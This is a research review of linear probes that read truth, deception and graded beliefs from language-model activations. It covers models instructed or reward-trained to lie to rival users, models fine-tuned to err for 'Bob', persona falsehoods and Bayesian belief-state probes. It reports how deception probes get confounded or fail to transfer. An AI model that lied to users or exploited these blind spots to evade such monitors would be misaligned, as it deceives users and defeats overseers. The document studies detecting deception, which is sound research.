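Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 differently worded instructions to lie to rivals, without changing the model's weights. A probe was trained on the ally trials from one reference wording, and its direction was then frozen. On rival trials from the other 14 wordings, the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When the probe was refitted to each wording's ally trials, the range was 0.080 to 1.000.

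For one wording, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080 on the same trials. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual check on new examples from the training condition would have missed the difference.

In the simple model, a small difference in probe direction can reverse the ranking of rival trials. Suppose a is 0.8 under the reference wording and 1.1 under another. The frozen direction (1, 0.8) gives a rival trial with bit 1 a score of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, and the refitted direction (1, 1.1) gives it 1 − 1.21 = −0.21. Bit-0 trials get the opposite scores, so the frozen probe ranks every pair correctly and the refitted one ranks every pair wrongly. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might conclude that the new wording had reversed the model's representation of truth.

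A frozen probe can fail on a new task even when a refitted one succeeds. When Jayabahu applied directions trained on both kinds of user to a task in which the model had to work out the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000. A frozen probe's failure shows only that the old direction no longer works, since refitting may find another that does. This is why Sturgeon and colleagues' results for fine-tuned characters depended partly on whether they used frozen or refitted probes. Refitted scores are easier to interpret if the training data in each condition include cases where truth and the confound disagree.

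### A bit the model has to work out

Because the prompt states the secret bit, a probe could be reading a copy of that bit. A harder version of the prompt gives two quantities and a rule instead. For example, if queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 when P holds fewer items than Q, then the bit is 0. The rule can be "fewer" or "more", so knowing which queue is longer is not enough to determine the bit.

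In Gemma 2 9B with an instruction to lie, a probe trained on both kinds of user was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes perfectly detected which quantity was larger and which rule applied, but the bit that depends on both was still unreadable. The probe therefore worked only after the model had combined the two. A frozen probe also transferred to new wordings of the task from layer 28 on, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98.

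Jayabahu then deliberately created a confound by training a probe only on prompts with the "more" rule, where the bit always matches which quantity is larger. The probe scored 1.000 on such prompts at layer 8. On prompts with the "fewer" rule, its AUROC was exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20 but 0.939 at layer 28, so even a narrowly trained probe can detect the intended property at a layer where that property is prominent enough.

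This version doesn't fully reproduce the main experiment. The model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to teach a model the harder game with reinforcement learning failed.

A model doesn't necessarily use a bit that a probe can read. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the direction trained on both kinds of user to the activations made at most two of 1,000 rival answers truthful. In a model given only an instruction to lie, adding different amounts of that direction varied the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on rival trials with bit 1, while the ally-trained direction varied it between 16% and 93%. The direction that reads the truth best therefore influenced the answer less. It makes sense that a direction mixed with the model's answer would change that answer more, but this means the more accurate probe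 has less support under the use criterion.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues found a more favourable result with a similar design. They fine-tuned eight models on 12 tasks, one task at a time, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob considers a sum true if its first digit is one too high, as in "31 + 24 = 65".

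A probe trained on Alice's examples could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues point out this ambiguity themselves. They tested the probes on Bob's examples and reported how much of the gap between a poor and a good probe each one closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC that a probe trained to predict Bob's answers gets when it is scored against the truth, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

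These results come from middle layers. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead, as Jayabahu also found. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe performs close to its best on the training condition. This rule needs no examples of false answers, but it works only if the truth becomes readable in an earlier layer than the model's answer.

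Bob's tasks also make the result more informative about what the model represents, because the model can reproduce some of his mistakes without the truth, whereas in the secret-bit game it needs the truth in order to state its opposite. For example, when Bob judges whether a review is positive, his answer depends only on whether it contains any word from a list of positive words. A probe could still recover the correct answer, which suggests that the model kept assessing the review even though its output didn't depend on the assessment. However, the model may have assessed reviews this way before fine-tuning, and longer training on Bob's answers might make it stop.

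### Training without labels

Training a probe without labels doesn't avoid the problem. CCS uses no labels and looks only for probabilities that are consistent with each other, but Levinstein and Herrmann noted that properties such as "true and commonly believed" also satisfy its consistency loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, that a property can satisfy the loss without involving truth at all.

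For any yes/no property of a question, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe that outputs h when the answer is "Yes" and 1 − h when it is "No" has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two outputs is always 0. A probe built this way to detect whether the question contains the word "banana" therefore has a CCS loss of 0. Which property CCS finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations and on where the search starts.

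Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added a sentence stating a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Logistic regression trained with correct labels could still predict whether the review was positive.

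In a subtler version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question, but its examples showed that she answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer for all topics.

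Farquhar and colleagues avoid claiming that these probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. When Alice's opinion is stated explicitly, a probe would do equally well by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. The subtler version is harder to explain this way, but a probe might still be detecting the answer one would expect from the examples.

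Mallen and colleagues found that CCS could work well if they chose its training data carefully. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the questions with both names. More varied data helps a probe trained with labels because the labels show which property to keep. Without labels, the variation may just add another prominent property for the probe to find.

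### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing probes on a much wider range of falsehoods. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who believes something false, for a total of 8,916 responses. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The system prompts named the character but did not tell the model what to answer.

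In the basic test, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so the label can be predicted from the prompt alone. The shared-persona test prevents this by placing both answers after the character prompt, which makes the true answer the one that is out of character.

Three further tests each set truth against one possible confound:

- **Likelihood.** In a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, the model comes to expect the wrong answer. On every item, it gave the false answer the higher probability.
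- **Persona belief.** The prompt states that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while the incorrect "[11]" has the right ones.

The table shows the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B. A value above 0.5 means that true answers tend to score higher. The eight earlier probes include ones based on the work of Marks and Tegmark, Bürger and colleagues, and Cooney. They fill nine rows because von Klinski and colleagues also adapted one of them, a probe for plain statements, to chat format.

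| Training data | Basic test | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True statements after honest or untruthful instructions, main axis of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
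| Role-plays with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
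| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the basic test, but two of those six fell below chance on the shared-persona test. One had been trained only on true statements, with only the instruction before them changing, so nothing in its training favored detecting truth over detecting honest-sounding instructions. The other, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

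The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, so supplying the model with unusual answers does not fully explain the drop. A character prompt may also change what the follow-up question means, since a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is in a sense lying.

Compliance was the hardest test. Every earlier probe but one scored below chance, and the exception scored poorly or below chance on other tests. Even the probe trained on plain text failed, although its training data contained no instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that training models to be honest has linked falsehood to rule-breaking inside them. Such probes may instead detect whether a reply is right in a broad sense that includes its format.

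Which confound a probe learns also depends on the model. On the persona-belief test, the probe trained on statements as chat replies scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The items in this test are so similar that a single feature could reverse nearly all of them at once, so the scores are less erratic than they look. Still, probes trained on the same data can evidently learn different properties in different models.

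### Teaching a probe to ignore obedience

The new probe is trained on affirmative and negated statements in chat format, and on questions that von Klinski and colleagues call forced-opposite. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled as true. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the obedient but false answer, so a probe that follows likelihood or compliance gets these examples wrong.

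Lampinen and colleagues had added opposite-day examples for much the same reason. Here is how each change to the original probe affected its scores on Llama, using statements about cities and translations only:

| Version | Basic test | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, activation at the last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Activation at the token that ends the turn | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
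| Statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on the characters came from reading the activation at a different token. The forced-opposite questions closed most of the remaining gap and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on compliance. The perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, because the training data directly target two of the confounds. The results for the characters are better evidence, because no character appeared in training. On the shared-persona test, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

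The new probe did not always come first. On Gemma 3's shared-persona test, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt beat it with a score of 0.934. There must also be other confounds, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 with a shared persona. The new probe may rely on a property that none of these tests varies. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed over longer conversations despite its opposite-day training.

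The weakest results were for fictional characters. The wizard had a shared-persona score of 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about reality. When the prompt addresses a wizard, it is also unclear whether a question such as "Is a winged horse a living animal?" is about the story or the real world. A model that takes it as a question about the story can answer "yes" without contradicting its beliefs about real horses.

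### Default belief as the target

Before calling a character's answer a lie, researchers have to decide whose belief it contradicts. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's default belief, which they establish by asking each question five times under the ordinary assistant prompt.

Their main reason is safety, because a false answer about medicine exposes a user to the same error whether the model is deceiving them or playing a medieval physician. The choice is also practical, because researchers can find out the default belief without looking at the activations and then use it as a fixed reference for every role.

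On the role-play view, however, the assistant's beliefs have no priority over those of other characters. A detector of default belief would also flag every false line in a play the user asked for, and Von Klinski and colleagues accept that such lines are not clear cases of deception. Their definition is better understood as a choice of what to measure, and a probe that follows the character's views could measure something else well.

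For conditional beliefs, the definition must also require that the reference answer come from asking the assistant again with the same information but without the role. If a prompt contains a reliable report of a new discovery, the assistant should change its answer, so an answer collected without the report would be the wrong reference.

The dataset also confounds default belief with fact. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the assistant answered incorrectly, so default belief and fact agree on all the rest. A probe for facts and a probe for default belief would get the same scores.

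In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected cases in which a model confidently misjudged its own answer. Directions trained to detect correct answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This is a failure if the goal is to detect errors, but it is the desired result if the goal is to measure belief. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would be the natural way to test for it.

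## Can a probe read degrees of belief as evidence comes in?

True-or-false labels can show whether a probe ranks statements correctly, but not whether 0.7 is the right probability for a particular statement. Checking degrees of conditional belief requires the correct value of P(H|Q) for each context. Nobody knows that value for "Paris is in France" after a surprising newspaper report. But if researchers write the rules of the process that generates the evidence, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact value after each new piece of evidence. They can then train a probe to output this value and test it on new contexts.

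### One update and a probe for it

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a simple process that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and starts again. An observer who knows the pattern but not the current position gives each position a probability of 1/3. The observer then sees a 1:

| What the 1 could be | Prior | Likelihood of a 1 | Product | Posterior | What comes next |
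|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fixed 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the fixed 1 |
| the fixed 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | the random digit |
| the random digit | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | the fixed 0 |

Dividing each product by their total, 1/2, gives the posterior. If H is "the next digit is the random one" and Q is the observation of the 1, then P(H) is 1/3 and P(H|Q) is 2/3. The full set of probabilities, here (0, 2/3, 1/3), is the observer's belief state, and the observer starts from it when the next digit arrives.

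A distributional probe outputs such a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It computes a linear score sᵢ for each possibility and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With two possibilities, this is the same as logistic regression. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the correct probabilities p to the probe's probabilities q:

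KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence used as the loss is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the belief state (0, 2/3, 1/3), a probe that outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives every possibility 1/3 has a loss of 0.46. A probe that outputs (0.01, 0.97, 0.02) correctly gives the second possibility the highest probability, but has a loss of 0.69 because its probabilities are far too extreme. AUROC would not penalise this error.

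### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of artificial processes with three to five hidden states. The models saw only the tokens. For every input, the researchers calculated the exact belief state and used linear regression to predict it from the residual stream. The regression minimised squared error rather than KL divergence.

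In one process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression reproduced this pattern from activations of only 64 numbers. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, so it was not just an artifact of fitting the regression to targets that form a fractal.

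A model could conceivably keep only its next-token prediction, without representing belief states. In the three-digit process, an observer who has seen "1, 0" does not know whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, while one who has seen "0, 1" knows that the random digit comes next. Both assign a probability of 0.5 to the next digit being 1. For the digit after that, the first observer assigns a probability of 0.75 to a 1, while the second is certain it will be 0.

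Shai and colleagues tested whether a model distinguishes belief states that predict the same next token. They used a process that generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched differences between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The model therefore kept information that its current prediction did not need. However, regression recovered the full belief state only when it used all the layers together. A probe that uses one layer, as most truth probes do, could miss part of a belief.

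### Learning a traveller's preferences

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to full-sized language models. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. The user's choices depend on hidden weights for departure time, duration, stops and price, and each weight has five possible values. A Bayesian assistant calculates the correct probabilities of these values after every round.

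The study compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B. One had no training on the task, one had learned to imitate the assistant's recommendations, and one had learned from the user's true choices. The version trained on the assistant agreed with it in 84% of cases and the version trained on true choices in 69%, where guessing gives 33%. The researchers then trained distributional probes for the probabilities after four rounds (the prior) and after five (the posterior). These are the results at the best layers:

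| | Trained on the assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, prior | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence, posterior | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with the belief update | 0.59 | 0.53 |

A probe that gave all five values equal probability would have a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77 for the prior, depending on the feature. Probes on the untrained version did little better, so most of what the other probes found must have come from fine-tuning. The last row is a proxy for the likelihood. It compares the change in activations between two rounds with the change in the assistant's beliefs, which differs somewhat from the likelihood because the same evidence moves a firm belief less than a weak one.

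The probes were less reliable when some of the user's choices were random. The decoded beliefs became too confident, with divergences of 0.52 and 0.58 even for the version trained on the assistant. Flattening the decoded beliefs reduced both divergences to below 0.1, but a nearly flat distribution may score well simply because the correct beliefs are uncertain. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that training the probes on noise-free conversations caused the problem. So in a new kind of context, a probe may give the wrong degrees of belief even if the model's own are correct.

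More accurate decoded beliefs did not go with better recommendations either. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that their probes cannot show whether the model uses the belief, so they changed the model's activations directly. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the assistant was most confident that the user liked, or disliked, a particular feature. They then blended this average in equal parts with a new conversation's activations at 33 tokens and eight layers.

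If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the new belief calls for a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The score averages accuracy on these two kinds of cases, so a model that never changed its answer would get 0.5. The version trained on the assistant scored 0.77, and the version trained on true choices scored 0.52. Random vectors had almost no effect. In the upper layers, the belief was still decodable, but changing it no longer affected the answer.

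The comparison somewhat favours the first version, because the researchers chose the layers and tokens to suit it. But another result also suggests that the second version encodes more than it uses. When the researchers calculated recommendations directly from the decoded beliefs, agreement with the assistant rose from 0.69 to 0.78 for the second version, but only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the first.

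Post-training can weaken a belief's effect on a model's decisions while leaving the belief decodable. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first trained small transformers to predict sequences that depend on two hidden variables, then trained them on a task that rewards knowledge of only one. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of the other variable that helps predict the next token was 98% as decodable as before, but its effect on the model's decisions had fallen to 15%. Reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the original model reached the same reward and preserved the effect in full. A probe could therefore find a belief in a chatbot that influenced the original model's predictions but no longer influences the chatbot's decisions.

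### Stories and personas

We can rarely compute a posterior for ordinary text, so in *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used the model's own judgements as probe targets. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations at the end of each sentence, recorded with no question in the prompt. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

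The probes could therefore track the model's rating of a story as it rose and fell. But they could not show that the model had updated correctly, because their target was the model's own rating. A rating is also not a probability. A 5 for happiness could mean that the model is certain the story is bittersweet, or that it can't yet tell whether the story is happy.

Adding a probe's direction across seven layers changed the ratings, but adding it at one layer had little effect because later layers cancelled it out. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Some spillover is reasonable, since a sadder story is usually less happy, but spillover makes it hard to change one belief in isolation.

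In an earlier paper, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treated context and steering as two ways of updating a belief. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as someone with psychopathic traits, and sometimes also steered the model towards the persona. They then measured the probability p that its next answer would match the persona, and fitted this formula:

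ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial inclination, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. Examples act as evidence with diminishing returns, while steering adds the same amount regardless of the number of examples, like a change in the prior.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach a probability of 0.5, because √16 = 4. If steering adds 2, four examples are enough. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answers for steering strengths left out of the fitting.

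This is good evidence that the effects of the two interventions add up, at least for the averages. But p is the probability of answering like the persona, and treating it as a belief assumes that the model answers with what it believes. p could equally measure how far the model has taken on a role. Steering also worked only in one or a few layers and had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. The formula covers only concepts with two options.

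In the example, the probability is 0.5 after either 16 examples without steering or four with it. Twenty more examples would raise it to about 0.88 without steering and about 0.95 with it. The current probability therefore does not determine how the model will respond to further examples.

### The evidence behind an answer

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, its current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations it counts for when the model revises it. In the paper's task, the model predicts tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown. If every chance is equally likely at the start, then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

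| Tosses so far | Probability of heads | After one more head | After 12 heads in 16 more tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 20 heads in 40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Let H be "the coin lands heads next time" and Q a report of one more head. P(H) is 0.5 in both contexts, but P(H|Q) is 0.60 in one and 0.51 in the other. A perfect probe for the current probability outputs 0.5 in both, and its training never rewards it for distinguishing them. Finding the conditional belief requires either adding Q to the context and probing again, or training the probe on more than the current probability.

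To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave models contexts with different proportions of heads, π, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ. They fitted the model's new estimate as c + aπ + Sκ, where c is a constant, and defined the weight as

w = m·a / S

For a Bayesian observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 16 × 4 = 64. Because w compares the effect of the old evidence with that of the new, it doesn't change if a model reports all its probabilities too close to 0.5.

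A list of 64 tosses and a summary of how many were heads and tails contain the same evidence about the coin. Both should have a weight of 64. In nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the lists were worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summaries between 9 and 151. The weight also depended on whether the question was about the next toss or about the number of heads expected in the next hundred:

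| Model | List, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The same problem appeared in a test that didn't rely on a fitted formula. Li and colleagues picked lists and summaries that led to nearly the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to each. Four of the six smaller models (up to 32 billion parameters) shifted their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. One shifted 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary, and only Qwen3-32B shifted about equally after both.

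Even the content of a model's current belief can depend on how one asks for it. When Llama 3.1 8B continued a list of 64 coin tosses, its probabilities followed the proportion of heads fairly well (a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). When it was asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, its answer hardly changed with the list (a slope of 0.02). A probe trained to predict one of these outputs would not measure the other.

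Three of the Qwen models did much better when they wrote out the counts before answering, and 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

Weight is also relevant to the difference between testimony and supposition. Li and colleagues either told the models that a source had reported a certain probability of heads or told them to assume that probability. Contrary tosses are a reason to doubt the source but not to drop an assumption. When asked about the next hundred tosses, five of the six smaller models correctly revised the reported probability, and all six correctly kept the assumed one. This suggests that adding contrary evidence could distinguish a belief from a supposition that initially has the same reading. The test is fragile for now, because four of the models also revised the assumed probability when asked about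 the next toss.

### Why steering may not last

Li and colleagues also steered models to the answer they would have reached from a different list, by adding a vector once, at the last few tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 42% of the content of a real list. The change was still there after a neutral passage of the same length, so the new evidence must have undone it. In Qwen3.8-27B, whose layers mostly process text differently, the steered belief lasted about as well as a real one.

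They propose that models re-read the text whenever they answer instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. A steered belief would then collapse because no text supports it. Consistent with this, copying the activations at the end of a list of 64 tosses into a list of eight did not increase the shorter list's weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, that weight stayed at about 2 tosses, compared with 21 for the long list.

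For probes, this would mean that the activation at the end of a context may contain the current answer but not how firmly the model holds it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a probe could read information at a position even if copying that information has no effect. But it suggests that a probe for conditional belief may need activations from after the new evidence, or from many positions at once.

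### From coins to ordinary claims

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested whether belief states also form when the evidence is spread through ordinary prose. One language model wrote the text while its activations were steered along one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours. The experimenter knew the writer's token probabilities under each direction and could therefore compute the exact posterior over directions at every token. A second, smaller model learned from the text alone.

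A linear probe on the second model explained 49% of the variation in the exact posterior. The direction it gave the highest probability was correct for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer, which had the advantage of knowing the writer's probabilities. The probe's results are well short of the nearly perfect ones on toy processes. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, still reached 41%. Most of the result therefore comes from the traces that each direction leaves in the text, and only a small part from the way the directions follow one another.

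Degrees of belief in ordinary claims are even harder to read. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for similar structures in models trained on natural text, and points out that nobody has the correct labels for the hidden variables in such text. Shai and colleagues add that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it.

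A coin's tosses and a uniform prior determine the same correct answer for every model, but the guidebook's stated 80% accuracy about altitudes determines only how strong the evidence is. The correct answer also depends on what the model already believed about the village. Two models with different prior knowledge could both be right to give different values of P(H|Q), so researchers would have to measure each model's prior before calculating its target.

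The artificial tasks show that language models can represent graded beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read, and that the models sometimes act on those beliefs. The probes in these studies predicted hidden states, preferences and ratings, not whether a statement is true. Testing whether a truth direction represents graded beliefs in the same way would require applying truth probes to statements in contexts where the correct probability is known.

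## How could a probe for conditional beliefs be trained and checked?

Dies and colleagues trained the closest published example of a probe for conditional beliefs, using sentences of the form "Given x, P" in a study of belief stability. Schouten and colleagues trained probes on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises, and Tsvilodub and colleagues trained theirs to output a computed posterior. Other researchers have tested several of the checks such a probe would need. But nobody appears to have trained a truth probe on affirmed, denied and irrelevant premises together, or to have built the laws of conditional probability into its loss. The design proposed here therefore combines tested and untested parts, and its example items are invented.

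### Choosing a target and labels

Suppose a prompt says "France has handed Paris over to Belgium", followed by the statement "Paris is in a monarchy". France is a republic and Belgium is a monarchy, so the right label for the statement depends on what the probe is meant to measure:

| Target | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Default belief | false | The ordinary assistant has no good reason to believe the claim. |
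| Belief granting the premise | true | Belgium is a monarchy. |
| What the context asserts | neither | The prompt says nothing about forms of government. |

Bao and colleagues draw part of this distinction, noting that following a false passage is acceptable if the goal is faithfulness to the passage, but not if the goal is factual correctness. Conditional belief differs from both goals because it involves taking the premise as true and combining it with the model's other knowledge, here about Belgium.

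The simplest source of labels is entailment. The researcher writes a premise that, combined with common knowledge, determines whether the hypothesis is true, and labels the hypothesis to match. These labels describe what a model should conclude, which may differ from what it does conclude. For example, a model that doesn't know Belgium is a monarchy could accept a premise that relies on this fact and still get the answer wrong. Researchers can ask the model about Belgium without the premise and drop the item if it doesn't know. They should keep items on which the model knows the background facts but fails to apply the premise, because a probe should reveal those failures.

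Labels could also come from the model's own behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. For weak models, it was a much worse summary. Asking a strong model "Granting this, how likely is it that Paris is in a monarchy?" may therefore produce good enough labels. However, a probe trained on these labels may learn to predict the model's answers rather than detect its beliefs. Behaviour can also hide errors because, as Tsvilodub and colleagues point out, an incorrect belief can lead to the same choices as a correct one.

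Computed posteriors give exact degrees of belief, but only in artificial tasks. A practical compromise would be to train the probe on entailment labels, then use tasks with known posteriors to check whether an output of 0.7 corresponds to a posterior of 0.7.

### One item in every cell

The dataset should cross four kinds of premise with true and false hypotheses and with several framings. The table shows one item with 12 contexts. Each context is followed by either "Paris is in a republic" or "Paris is in a monarchy", making 24 cells. The last two columns give the labels for belief conditional on the premise.

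| Premise | Report | Supposition | Fiction | Republic | Monarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | A newspaper reports that France has handed Paris over to Belgium. | Suppose that France has handed Paris over to Belgium. | In a novel, France has handed Paris over to Belgium. | false | true |
| Denied | A newspaper reports that France has not handed Paris over to Belgium. | Suppose that France has not handed Paris over to Belgium. | In a novel, France has not handed Paris over to Belgium. | true | false |
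| Irrelevant | A newspaper reports that a bakery in Oslo has closed. | Suppose that a bakery in Oslo has closed. | In a novel, a bakery in Oslo has closed. | true | false |
| Absent | Here is a newspaper. | Here is a thought experiment. | Here is a novel. | true | false |

The premise and the hypotheses share only the word "Paris", so a probe can't tell the hypotheses apart by counting shared words. A probe for default belief could be trained on the same activations. In the supposition and fiction columns, its labels would differ from the conditional-belief labels only in the affirmed row, so that row shows whether the two probes measure different things.

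A probe that ignores the context gets 18 of the 24 cells right, or 75%. Giving the affirmed row three times the weight of each of the other rows reduces its accuracy to 50%, because each hypothesis is then true half the time.

This item still contains a confound, because the affirmed premise always reverses the usual answer. A probe could exploit this pattern while ignoring the premise's content. The dataset therefore also needs true premises, such as "Paris still belongs to France", which leave the usual answers in place when affirmed.

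The dataset should also include framings that add no information. Poulis and colleagues presented the same statements on their own, after "Is the following correct?", after a request to answer TRUE or FALSE, and after a question about whether the model could evaluate them. They had found that asking for a verdict can change a probe's geometry even though the request provides no evidence.

### Why some cells need a "neither" label

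Denying that Paris still belongs to France doesn't reveal which country has it, so neither hypothesis follows. The problem is more common with places the model knows nothing about. Here are the labels for an invented city:

| Premise | "Brovelin is in a republic" | "Brovelin is in a monarchy" |
|---|---|---|
| Brovelin is in Belgium. | false | true |
| Brovelin is not in Belgium. | neither | neither |
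| A bakery in Oslo has closed. | neither | neither |
| (none) | neither | neither |

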